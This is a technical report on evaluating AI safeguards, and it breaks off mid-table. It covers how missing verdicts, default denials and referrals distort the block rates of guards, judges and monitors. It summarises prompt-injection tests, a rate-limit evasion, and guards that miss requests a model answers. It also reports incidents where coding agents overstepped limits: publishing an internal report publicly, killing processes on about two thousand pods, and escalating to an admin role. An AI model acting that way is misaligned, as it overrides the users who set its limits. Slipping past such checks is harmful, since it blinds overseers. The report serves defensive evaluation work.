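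A forum post shows how persistent such a failure could be. In January 2025, henry_coding101 (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, described adding a blocklist because the filter did not detect a Cantonese term for self-harm. The blocklist rejected prompts easily, but according to the post's title, the filter's result was always an error. This is one user's account and doesn't show how common the problem was. For such an application, the absence of a flag would have given no information about whether the content was harmful, since no response had a usable filter result. Microsoft's *Content filtering* recommends that customers do their own testing, and the handling of that error object is an obvious thing to test.

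The table sets out how each safeguard presents the three results that an evaluator needs to tell apart.

| Safeguard | With no verdict | Checked and clean | Checked and flagged | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, own classifier requests | Fails closed, but may ask the user if the conversation is too long | Action runs | Denial with a reason, usually the matched rule | Denial with a message that the check failed, or a permission prompt |
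| Claude Code, server-side review | Fails closed, and stops the turn after ten responses | Action runs | Denial with a reason, usually the matched rule | Denial with a message that the server gave no verdict |
| Claude Code, review of subagent reports | Fails open | Report arrives | Report arrives with a security warning | A note to verify the work if the classifier is unavailable, or a security warning if a safety check refused the review |
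| Codex auto-review | Fails closed, by implication | Action runs | Denial with the reviewer's reasons | Timeout reported separately |
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Fails open, by implication | Response arrives with no error in the filter's result | Error on the call, or "content_filter" as the finish reason | Error object in the filter's result |

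## How do published evaluations count cases without a verdict?

An evaluator can count a case without a verdict as blocked, count it as missed, exclude it, or report it in a separate category. Published evaluations of AI safeguards use all four methods, and some papers use more than one.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested SafeAgents, a guard that inspects the actions a coding agent proposes before they run. A scanner looks at each action first and sends some of the doubtful ones to a language model, which acts as judge. In one set of 80 runs, the judge received 18 actions. It returned six readable verdicts, all of them blocks. The software could not read the other 12 replies, and SafeAgents, which was in fail-closed mode, blocked those actions too. The four rules describe the same 18 actions as follows:

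| Rule for the 12 unreadable replies | Judge's block rate |
|---|---|
| Count as blocked | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| Count as missed | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Leave out | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Report separately | 6 blocks and 12 cases without a verdict |

Singh and Srinivasa reported the 12 separately, as judge errors, and then replayed all 18 inputs to find the cause. The judge's replies were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the same 12 cases failed again because the judge reached the limit before finishing its answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, all 18 replies were readable and all 18 were blocks. Counting the 12 as blocked would therefore have matched the judge's answers under the higher limit. But the replay did not test the judge on harmless actions, and a judge that blocks everything would also have scored 18 out of 18.

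### Counting a missing verdict as a block

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Access*, studied attacks in which an outsider persuades an agent to spend its owner's resources, for example by running the outsider's training job on the owner's hardware. Their defence, ResGate, uses a small language model to identify which resource each request would use and how. Ordinary code then compares the answer with a list of permitted uses. If the model's reply is unreadable, or the call still fails after three retries, ResGate rejects the request and records an "uncertain rejection". These cases "are not removed from the sample".

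The log has a separate class for missing verdicts, but the headline metric does not. Zeng and colleagues define the interception rate as all block decisions divided by 750, the number of attacks that had succeeded without a defence. An uncertain rejection therefore counts as an interception and also lowers the attack success rate, which fell from 84.1% to 23.6% with ResGate in place. Zeng and colleagues do not publish the number of uncertain rejections. The log may also undercount them, because when a readable reply names a non-existent resource category, the resulting rejection appears to be logged as a "policy rejection".

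The results on authorised tasks limit how many of ResGate's blocks could have been uncertain rejections. The attack success rates imply that ResGate blocked about 540 of the 750 attacks, or 72%. With ResGate running, the agent completed 89.3% of 900 authorised tasks, so ResGate blocked at most 10.7% of them for any reason. If the extraction failed no more often on attacks than on authorised tasks, at most about 80 of the 540 blocks were uncertain rejections. In that case, ResGate still blocked about 69% of the attacks on which it had a usable answer. The true number of uncertain rejections is probably much smaller, since the agent failed almost as many authorised tasks without any defence.

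Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule to the output of the model that a safeguard protects. They automatically classified empty responses as refusals, to allow for filtering by the model's provider. This is a reasonable guess for a hosted model, since a provider's filter may return nothing. But a reply can also be empty because the model ran out of tokens, as happened to the judge in eight of the 12 failed replies in Singh and Srinivasa's replay. The rule has little effect on Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, because they counted a guardrail's blocks by exact match with its fixed refusal text. Empty responses could therefore inflate the count of the model's own refusals, but not the count of the guardrail's blocks.

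### Counting a missing verdict as an error

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HazardAuditor*, trained a model that reads the record of an agent's session, writes an analysis and ends with the verdict "safe" or "unsafe". They also tested it on 6,400 single queries, half of them unsafe, and it classified 88.89% correctly. They kept unreadable replies in the total as errors and reported a parse rate of 99.89% alongside the accuracy. A parse rate is close to what this report calls verdict coverage, but it does not always include calls that returned nothing.

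Readers can use the parse rate to check whether the rule matters. It implies seven unreadable replies, and the published error counts indicate that three were to unsafe queries and four to safe ones. The model flagged 81.28% of the unsafe queries. Counting the three unreadable replies as catches would raise that figure to 81.38%.

Feng and colleagues report no parse rates for the competing models in their main comparison, and one model's rate would probably change the conclusion. They tested AgentDoG1.5-4B, another model that judges agent sessions, on four sets of 200 sessions, each set half safe and half unsafe. Its accuracy was between 10.5% and 21%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet its average precision was between 72% and 80%, so when it called a session safe or unsafe, it was usually right.

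The two figures cannot both be true of a model that answered every case, because on a balanced set a model with 19% accuracy and no missing verdicts cannot have an average precision above 19%. Most sessions probably received no usable verdict and counted as errors. For the sessions recorded from Claude Code, the figures would fit a model that gave a verdict on about 50 of the 200 and was right on 38. Failing to return a verdict so often would be a serious fault in a safeguard, but it would need a different fix from misjudging four sessions out of five.

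### A parser that gave a working model a score of zero

In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) measured how much a faulty parser can change a score. They studied OpenSOC-AI, a version of the small language model TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) that its developers had fine-tuned to classify security log entries. For each entry, the model writes a short report that includes the threat's type and severity. Garware and Zisad retrained the model on 450 labelled entries, ran it on 50 others, and scored each report with two parsers.

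The strict parser followed the original evaluation code and searched each reply for a field called THREAT_TYPE, but the model wrote "Threat Type". The parser ignored capitalization but required the underscore, so it found no threat type in any reply. It raised no error, and the scoring script marked all 50 answers wrong.

The tolerant parser accepted both spellings, cut off replies that had started to repeat the prompt, and mapped detailed labels to 13 broad categories. Garware and Zisad then gave the same 50 entries to Claude Sonnet, a much larger general model with no special training for the task, and scored its answers under the same rules.

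| Model and parser | Threat type correct | Severity correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSOC-AI, strict parser | 0% | 58% |
| OpenSOC-AI, tolerant parser | 76% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet, tolerant parser | 88% | 58% |

The severity column is a useful control. Both parsers could find the word "Severity", so the severity score stayed at 58% while the threat-type score changed by 76 points. The small model seemed to trail Claude Sonnet by 88 points under the strict parser, but by 12 points under the tolerant one.

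The underscore fully explains the 0%, but the 76% also depends on the translation into broad categories. Correcting only the field name in the strict parser might have given a score below 76%. Garware and Zisad did not measure how often the tolerant parser credits a wrong answer, and 50 entries is a small sample. The model got all four entries wrong in each of three similar categories (reconnaissance, brute force and credential stuffing), which accounts for all 12 remaining errors.

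The missing verdicts lowered the measured result in this study because the script counted them as errors, but the same fault would raise it in a fail-closed safeguard. If the safeguard needed the threat type to decide, the strict parser would find none in any reply and the enforcement point would deny every request. The reported catch rate would then be 100%, even though the model was the same.

Garware and Zisad advise readers to treat accuracy figures from such parsers as lower bounds until someone has verified the parser. The figures are lower bounds when unreadable replies count as errors and the parser rarely credits a wrong answer. When unreadable replies count as blocks, the reported catch rate is instead an upper bound on the checker's detection rate among checked cases.

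They also propose that evaluators inspect every category with accuracy below 50% and report separately how many failures were wrong answers, empty replies and parser faults. Separating these causes is right, but the threshold would miss some parser faults. A parser that loses a third of the replies could lower a score from 90% to 60% without triggering an inspection.

### Leaving the case out

Singh and Srinivasa left out whole runs when the judge had failed in them. Their 80 runs covered several combinations of controls. In some, SafeAgents worked alone. In others they added a sandbox that blocked the agent's access to the network, and in one set a mediator outside the sandbox delivered the requests that SafeAgents had approved. They published the number of harmful, valid and planned attack runs for each combination, so the effect of each rule is easy to calculate:

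| Controls | Harmful / valid / planned runs | Attack success, invalid runs counted as harmless | Attack success, invalid runs left out | Attack success, invalid runs counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 12 / 12 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Sandbox | 0 / 12 / 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeAgents | 4 / 8 / 12 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| SafeAgents and sandbox | 0 / 9 / 12 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| SafeAgents, sandbox and mediator | 2 / 7 / 12 | 17% | 29% | 58% |

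All 12 invalid runs were attacks against configurations that used SafeAgents. Excluding them leaves seven to nine runs in each row with SafeAgents and 12 in each of the others, which changes the mix of attacks. Singh and Srinivasa warn that the valid runs are therefore not directly comparable across configurations. They calculated the worst-case column themselves and describe its figures as bounds, not observations. SafeAgents alone might have let through between a third and two thirds of the attacks.

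Zeng and colleagues also excluded runs as non-evaluable if the software that ran the test failed or the model that scored the attack returned an error. They counted a failure of the defence as a block. The distinction makes sense because a broken scorer isn't the safeguard's fault, but both kinds of failure can look like "the model did not answer" in a log.

### Reporting a class of its own

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) has the most explicit rule of these papers. Liu compared five ways of controlling what an agent may do through outside tools, using 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks. A timeout, an unexpected exception, a failed start or an unmet precondition makes a trial inconclusive and is "not evidence that the attack was prevented". Liu counted an attack as prevented only if the harmful effect did not occur and an action by the control explained why,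 such as a denial, withheld content or a pause for approval.

Liu's results have a column for uncertain trials, which held one entry in the main comparison. The attack in that trial was to reuse an old approval, so a legitimate action had to be approved first. The control being tested declined every approval request, including that one, so the attack never began. Liu reported three attacks as successful, 14 as prevented and one as inconclusive. Counting the inconclusive trial as prevented would have given 15 of 18.

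The rule also covers legitimate tasks. Liu called an incomplete task a "false rejection" only if a policy had rejected it, and recorded the others by their cause.

Liu then tested two live models by planting malicious instructions in the material they read. The instructions reached gpt-6.1-sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but it never tried to carry them out. There was nothing to intercept, so Liu left that model's interception rate undefined. A rate of either 100% or 0% would have been meaningless. The other model, deepseek-v4-pro, did attempt some of the attacks, and the two strongest controls blocked all of them (seven of seven under one, three of three under the other).

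Of deepseek-v4-pro's 128 sessions, 20 ended in a timeout, a truncated reply or a turn limit. The evaluation counted none of these endings as prevention, but it counted the attack as successful if the harm had occurred before the session broke off. Under this rule, an unreliable test setup cannot improve a control's score, although it can leave few cases to score.

Under the rule, a default denial, where a control refuses an action because its own check failed, might still count as the explanation for a prevented attack. Liu's separate score for log quality helps with this problem because it requires every denial to include a reason.

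Singh and Srinivasa treated unfinished runs differently. In their largest test, each agent could take at most ten steps, and 24 of the 180 attack runs reached that limit. They kept all 24 in the denominators and counted them as runs without harm. This is fairly defensible because they checked the saved files and the data that had reached the receiving servers, so they observed that no harm occurred within ten steps, though not that a control prevented it.

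With SafeAgents-style checks alone (the test used the authors' own simpler guard), six of 36 attack runs did harm and six others reached the step limit. The harm rate is 17% if the unfinished runs are included and 20% if they are excluded. Only two of the 36 runs without any control reached the limit, compared with four to six for each set of controls. Some agents may have spent their steps working around refusals. If so, the controls partly caused the unfinished runs, and excluding them would hide that effect.

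### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In the study with paid testers, the testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). According to Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and the commands never ran.

Anthropic also states that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

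| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Every command is listed as either blocked or allowed, and the total equals the number of testers, so the table has no third outcome. Anthropic's post does not mention timeouts, an unavailable classifier or unreadable replies. The classifier may have returned a verdict on every command, perhaps after retries, which are easy to arrange in a test with a fixed set of commands. If some verdicts were missing, the post does not show which column those commands were counted in. Claude Code itself denies most actions when a verdict is missing, but nothing in the post shows that the test followed the same rule.

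The classifier's lead over the human testers does not depend on whether its 937 blocks include some default denials, because 794 of them would have to be default denials to bring its own catches down to the testers' 143. There is also weak evidence that overlong conversations did not cause many default denials. If they had, the classifier's block rate would probably have risen with session length, but it stayed flat, even as the testers grew less careful and went from refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

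The 89% figure is less certain than the ranking. All the planted commands were dangerous, so there is no block rate for harmless commands that could reveal an outage.

### A customer's denials as evidence of "real work"

The same post says denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions show the classifier "doing real work". It does not break down the denials by cause or say how many a person reviewed and found correct.

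Denials reported as a share of sessions are especially hard to interpret, because a session counts if it contains even one denial. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls, as in Anthropic's own sample, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, provided the errors are independent. Gusto's figure could therefore arise even if no action was dangerous. The same 10% would result if the classifier made no mistakes but returned no verdict on 0.4% of calls, and those calls were denied by default. Neither calculation shows that this happened at Gusto, but both show that the figure is weak evidence about detection.

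*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, interprets a similar figure in the opposite way. It estimates that the safety classifiers around Anthropic's Fable 5 model send about 5% of a user's ordinary queries to the less capable Opus model. The reviewer considers this a drawback and says Anthropic should reduce the rate to 1% and then to 0.1%, because the vast majority of requests are not malicious. An intervention rate can count for or against a safeguard, depending on what the safeguard stopped.

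The post gives better evidence of genuine detections in three incidents from Anthropic's own use of auto mode. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Each account identifies the action and what was wrong with it, so a reader can judge whether the denial was correct, but three selected cases can't establish the rate of genuine detections.

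### Attack success rates in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and risks. Press coverage of recent cards for Claude models reports the effect of safeguards mainly as attack success rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* cites the Claude Opus 5 card as showing that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, a result that holds only with auto mode on. According to VentureBeat, the Claude Opus 4.6 card gives results with and without safeguards for an agent that uses a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

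An attack success rate counts all failed attacks the same way, whether the model ignored the attack, a classifier flagged it, or a classifier returned no verdict and the software refused to continue. The rate is therefore a fair measure of how safe the whole system was during the test, but it does not measure a classifier's block rate.

Occasional default denials would usually lower the attack success rate over 200 attempts much less than the single-attempt rate, because an attacker with 200 tries needs only one to get through. With a fail-open safeguard, timeouts are more likely to inflate the 200-attempt rate, since one timeout in 200 attempts may be enough for the attack to succeed.

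## When a verdict did arrive, did the checker earn the catch?

After an evaluator removes every default denial from the results, something other than the checker may still have stopped some of the remaining attacks. The model behind the checker may have refused on its own, or a person may have made the decision after a referral. Sometimes a control built for another purpose ended the attack first.

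### Separating the guard's refusals from the model's

Many chatbots have a guard, a checker that screens each prompt before the model sees it. The model is also trained to refuse harmful requests, so the user gets a refusal whether the guard blocks the prompt or the model declines it.

Zhang and colleagues separated guard blocks from the model's own refusals using responses that such experiments already store. When their guard blocked a prompt, the software returned a fixed refusal text and never passed the prompt to the model, so no prompt could produce both a guard block and a model refusal. They counted responses that exactly matched this text as guard blocks and had a language model identify refusals among the rest. A looser match would have counted some of the model's own refusals as guard blocks.

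They placed one text-only guard, WildGuard, in front of two open models and tried two ways of disguising harmful requests, with 100 prompts for each combination. The three settings differed only in what the guard read:

| What the guard read | Guard blocks per 100 prompts | Model's own refusals | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
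| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An ordinary results table would describe all three settings the same way. A deployed guard can encounter the first two but not the third, because it has no access to the text that the attacker has hidden. An evaluator can create the third setting by accident, because some test software stores the plain and disguised versions side by side. Attack success was 25% to 48% in the second setting and 1% in the third, and readers would probably attribute the difference to better detection. Zhang and colleagues found the conditions for this mistake in several released test programs, but could identify only one inflated result, which was in their own measurements.

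Systems can also refuse at similar rates when their guards contribute very different amounts. On one model, with the requests in images, the system refused 100 of 100 prompts with a guard that can read images and 91 of 100 with a text-only guard. The image-reading guard produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the text-only guard produced none of the 91. The difference is easier to see with Pixtral-12B, a more compliant model. Attackers using these requests succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the image-reading guard.

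Even a correct count of the guard's blocks can overstate how much the guard reduces attack success. In the second setting, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 prompts per 100, but attack success was only 9 to 20 points lower than with no guard. By subtraction, 10 to 19 of the blocked prompts in each combination would probably have failed anyway. These figures are rough because a model's answers vary between runs.

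The exact match works only if the fixed text always comes from a real block. If fail-closed software returns the same text after a timeout, the match counts the timeout as a detection, and only a separate reason code can distinguish it from a real block.

For agents, *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a finer split taken from an earlier method called GDA Measurement. It separates attacks that the model refuses, those that deliver part of their malicious content, those that a control around the agent intercepts, and those that get through. No category covers outages, so a default denial would probably count as an interception.

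### Why a constant answer detects nothing

The text-only guards in the image test allowed every prompt, harmful or harmless. They received a placeholder instead of the image, so by a strict definition these were no-verdict cases. Their verdict coverage was still recorded as 100%, because they returned an answer every time without an error.

A guard's verdict is evidence about a request only if the guard tends to give different verdicts on harmful and harmless requests. A guard that denied everything would produce 100% of the system's refusals without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so producing a high share of refusals doesn't prove that a guard detects harm.

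A working guard can still block most requests that look suspicious, whether or not they are harmful. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were in plain text. Its block rate was only 22 points lower on harmless requests that the evaluators had picked because they look suspicious, which implies it blocked 78% of them. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the 100 harmful requests, but its gap was 71 points. Both guards did well when the harmless requests were ordinary ones, with gaps of 87 points for WildGuard and 80 for Llama Guard 3.

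A test made only of attacks can also make more complex statistics, such as correlations, uninformative. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured whether safeguards tend to miss the same attacks. One guard blocked 96% of the attacked prompts, so it had few misses to compare with those of the other safeguards. If a guard blocks every prompt in the test, its correlation with another safeguard is undefined, whether it recognizes attacks or would block any prompt.

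### Catching what the model already refuses

A guard can classify a request correctly and still not change the outcome, because the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measures how often this happens.

The test used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording with the same aim. For each wording, Karne drew eight responses from the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT and counted the request as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. Karne then ran the same requests through four text guards, setting each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. The table gives the share of requests that each guard flagged:

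| Guard | Indirect, model refused | Indirect, model answered | Direct, model refused | Direct, model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 83% | 35% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 91% | 69% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 89% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 78% | 39% |

Every guard did worse on the requests the model answered than on those it refused. This was also true for the blunt wording, but the model answered only 12 of those requests, too few for a precise estimate. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 94 of the indirect requests, and the model refused about 80 of those anyway. Three monitors that read the model's internal activations instead of the text flagged 66% to 71% of the refused indirect requests and only 21% to 24% of the answered ones.

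An ordinary benchmark score hides the gap because the model refuses most of the requests, answering only 60 of the 647 in their original wording. A monitor that flagged every refused request and none of the answered ones would score 91% without stopping any of the harmful answers in the test.

Karne checked whether indirect requests are milder, which would make the model right to answer them and the guards right to let them pass. The check used the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer wording. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original request, and for 297 of the 344 (86%) both rated at least one answer harmful. The guards let through between 153 and 321 of the 344.

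A catch on a request the model would refuse is still a detection, because the verdict was correct, and it can alert the operator to a user who keeps trying. Karne's conclusion that such a catch "adds nothing" is therefore slightly too strong. Eight refusals also don't prove that a model always refuses, since a model that complies with a request 5% of the time will refuse it eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

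The gap may not extend to prompt injection. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) ran real injections against two small models and found that 41% and 43% succeeded with no defence except a detector. Injections the detector missed succeeded about as often as those it caught, so it was neither better nor worse at catching the dangerous ones. A possible explanation is that chat models and guards both react to requests that sound harmful, while an injected instruction can sound ordinary.

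An evaluator needs a run without the checker to know what it adds. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a set of office tasks on which no attack succeeded, even with no defence. The agent read the planted instruction and ignored it. A defence tested only on those tasks would have a perfect record even if it did nothing. With no defence, one leading model in Shaw's tests fell for only 1 of 43 attacks. Adding a language model as judge did not improve security, but it brought the false-rejection rate to 11.5%.

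Other checkers can make a checker redundant, just as the model can. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a layer of written rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 called for a block. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that the original rules combined with any three of the judges had missed.

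### When the verdict is a referral

If an evaluator scores every referral of an attack as a catch, the checker gets credit for decisions a person has not yet made.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş showed how much this can matter by auditing CASCADE, their own defence against prompt injection, one decision at a time. CASCADE compares each text with written rules and known examples, and can also ask a local language model to review some of its referrals. The test set held 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious. The audit gives these results with and without the language model:

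| | Without the language model | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 1,525 | 1,525 |
| Referred to a person | 3,424 | 1,932 |
| Denied | 51 | 1,543 |
| Attacks caught, if referrals count | 94.77% | 94.77% |
| Attacks caught, if only denials count | 0.80% | 42.28% |
| False-positive rate, if referrals count | 11.70% | 11.70% |
| False-positive rate, if only denials count | 1.51% | 4.73% |

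Without the language model, CASCADE denied only 28 of the 3,479 attacks by itself and referred 68.5% of all traffic to a person. Counting referrals as catches gives the same run an apparent detection rate of 94.77%.

The result then depends on the reviewers, whom the study did not test. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If CASCADE's reviewers did no better, they would stop about 445 of the 3,269 referred attacks, and CASCADE and its reviewers together would stop about 14% of all attacks. Dedicated reviewers would probably do better than people clicking through prompts, but they would have to review two thirds of all traffic, which could make it hard to concentrate.

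The 68.5% also reflects the test set, in which 70% of the texts were malicious. CASCADE referred 94% of the malicious texts but only 10% of the harmless ones. If those rates held in traffic where 1% of requests were attacks, it would refer about 11% of requests, and more than nine in ten of those would be harmless.

The language model turned 1,492 referrals into denials, of which 1,443 were attacks and 49 were harmless. The scores that count referrals did not change, because they treat a referral and a denial as the same result. Only a switch from "refer" to "allow" could have changed them, and CASCADE's policy code allowed none of the 90 referred texts that the model judged not malicious (57 correctly). These scores therefore show no benefit from the model, which took about 2.5 seconds per call, even though it cut the review queue from 68.5% to 38.6% of traffic.

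In the run without the language model, CASCADE denied only 51 texts. Its documented rule, which denies a text when the text's score passes a threshold, produced 24 of these denials, all among the first 48 requests, while a component that sets the threshold was still warming up. The other 27 came from an output guard, which is meant to inspect responses for leaked credentials. The test data contained no responses, so the software gave the guard the first 100 characters of each input instead. The guard reacted mostly to words such as "password", and 23 of the 27 texts it denied were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. These were the only harmless texts CASCADE denied in that run, so the 1.51% false-positive rate comes entirely from the output guard's patterns and doesn't measure the components meant to detect prompt injection.

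Yang found that comparisons between checkers also depended on how referrals were counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions that called for a block, while the others referred between 2 and 17. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals counted as catches or misses, and each reversal favoured the judge that referred most. The choice also changed how much a rule layer seemed to add to a group of three judges. When referrals counted as misses, the rules caught 86 actions that the judges had missed across the four possible groups, while a fourth judge caught 22. When referrals counted as catches, the figures were 31 and 21. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so reported every result both ways.

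### Attacks that end before the checker matters

A rate limiter can stop an attack before any detector recognises it. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, attacked small test servers with different defences. One had only usage controls, including a limit of five requests per second per address, and no filter for harmful requests or leaked data. On a server with no defences, the attack scanner recorded 12 findings of successful jailbreaks, 9 of leaked sensitive data and 3 of leaked system prompts. On the server with usage controls, all three counts fell to zero because the limiter cut the scanner off before its attacks could finish.

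A separate test gave a similar false impression. The server with usage controls and a fully defended one appeared to block 98% to 100% of attacks. When Maiorano slowed the requests to stay below the rate limit, the block rates fell to 0% and 10%. The limiter had prevented attacks sent in a burst, so the first result was accurate at that speed. But it was not evidence that either server could recognise an attack, and an operator who later raised the limit for heavy users would unknowingly bring back the leaks.

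In the benchmark that Shaw audited, 39 of 43 malicious instructions never reached the agent, because the software planted them only if a description matched one of four fixed phrases. The software gave no warning and still counted each run as an attack. If scoring checks only for harm, a defence would get credit for resisting instructions the agent never received. Shaw's corrected test stops if it can't plant the instruction, and records which layer blocked each call, so readers can distinguish attacks a defence stopped from those the agent never attempted.

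A test can also end in the right answer for the wrong reason. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that decides whether an agent may use something it has obtained, such as a credential or a cloud server. For each test case, Zhu and Wang specify in advance the stage at which the check should fail and the error code it should give. If a case fails earlier for an unrelated reason, they don't count it as a detection. For example, if the system rejects an expired permit because of a misspelt field name, the test hasn't shown that the system notices expired permits.

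They also built their tests to avoid such accidents. In 74 of their 89 tampering tests, they changed a field in a permit or receipt and then recalculated the chain of hashes (digital fingerprints) that protects the records. Without that step, a mismatched hash could have caused every rejection, whichever field they had changed. This precaution is especially important for fail-closed systems, where almost any mistake in a test causes a denial, which looks like a success.

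### Attribution and the safety of the whole system

You can know which component stopped an attack without knowing whether the system was safe. Zhang and colleagues say that their work "measures attribution and does not answer efficacy". On one of their models, 6 of 100 image prompts succeeded without a guard, and 4 succeeded with each of the text-only guards. The guards blocked nothing, but the model refused most of the requests, so the system was fairly safe against that attack.

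A defence can work well without detecting much. SemanticSmooth, which Zhang and colleagues tested, rewords each prompt several times and takes a majority vote over the results. With one model and one style of disguise, it cut attack success from 57% to 2%. The researchers attribute this protection to the rewording rather than to any recognition of the harmful request. With another style of disguise, 30% to 49% of attacks still succeeded.

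A system that stops nearly every attack may still be of little use. In one comparison on Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety result refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests.

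## Does a denial caused by a failure deserve any credit?

A default denial deserves credit for preventing harm but not for detecting an attack, and it should also count as an interruption. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants have long made a similar distinction, measuring failures to respond to a hazard separately from shutdowns that happen without one. A third measure combines the two, but engineers have criticised it because a system can score better by failing more often.

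### How industrial shutdown systems fail

A safety instrumented system uses sensors, a controller and devices such as valves to bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. A *demand* is an event that requires the system to act, such as dangerously high pressure in a pipeline. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* gives such a system two main functions: to act when a demand occurs, and not to act otherwise.

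A *dangerous failure* leaves the system unable to act on a demand, for example because a valve has stuck open. Engineers call the failure *detected* if an automatic self-test finds it, and *undetected* if it stays hidden until a manual test or a demand. A *safe failure* makes the system act without a demand, or makes that more likely, as when a sensor reports high pressure in a pipeline at normal pressure. If the plant then shuts down with no hazard present, engineers call this a *spurious trip*.

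The same fault can be safe or dangerous depending on the design. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a valve that loses its hydraulic supply. The loss is a dangerous failure if the valve needs hydraulic pressure to move to its safe position, and a safe failure if the valve moves there when the pressure disappears. A fail-closed AI safeguard resembles the second design because it denies when its checker is unavailable.

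Safe failures can still do damage. Hauge and colleagues call them "by no means without consequences", since a plant loses production, may have to burn off gas, and then faces the hazards of starting up again. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 7. Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, describe a spurious trip of a railway signalling system. Until staff have a full overview, they control the trains manually and are more likely to let two trains onto the same section of track. The unwanted action can also be dangerous in itself, as when an airbag inflates while someone is driving.

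### Two measures kept apart

The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that the system cannot act when a demand comes. Suppose staff test the system at regular intervals. A hidden failure can begin at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test reveals it. Multiplying that time by the rate of such failures gives the share of time in which the system could not respond:

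PFD ≈ rate of undetected dangerous failures × test interval / 2

With one undetected dangerous failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.0044, or roughly one failure in 230 demands.

The *spurious trip rate* is the average number of spurious trips in a given time. IEC 61511, the process industry standard, requires designers to specify the maximum acceptable rate. Ye (2020) writes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that safety engineers often ignore this requirement because they concentrate on the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

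Improving one measure can worsen the other. Ye describes a pipeline with two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow. The second valve protects the plant if the first sticks open, but either valve can close by mistake, so the spurious trip rate doubles. Fail-closed AI checkers have the same problem. If an action needs approval from two checkers, and each independently returns no verdict in 20% of cases, at least one verdict will be missing in 36%.

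Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 12. Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, distinguish spurious trips caused by a false demand, such as sunlight that sets off a fire detector, from those caused by a fault inside the system. In an AI safeguard, a false demand corresponds to a false positive, which better judgement by the checker would prevent. An internal fault corresponds to a default denial of harmless work, which better judgement would not prevent.

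### The safe failure fraction

IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also uses the *safe failure fraction* (SFF), calculated from failure rates:

SFF = (safe + detected dangerous) / (safe + detected dangerous + undetected dangerous)

The SFF estimates the chance that a failure is either safe or detected. It counts a detected dangerous failure as safe on the assumption that someone repairs it promptly and takes precautions in the meantime.

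Suppose a component has 2 safe failures, 1 detected dangerous failure and 1 undetected dangerous failure per million hours. Its SFF is 3/4, or 75%. Now suppose the manufacturer changes the component so that it has 16 safe failures instead of 2:

| | Original component | Changed component |
|---|---|---|
| Safe failures per million hours | 2 | 16 |
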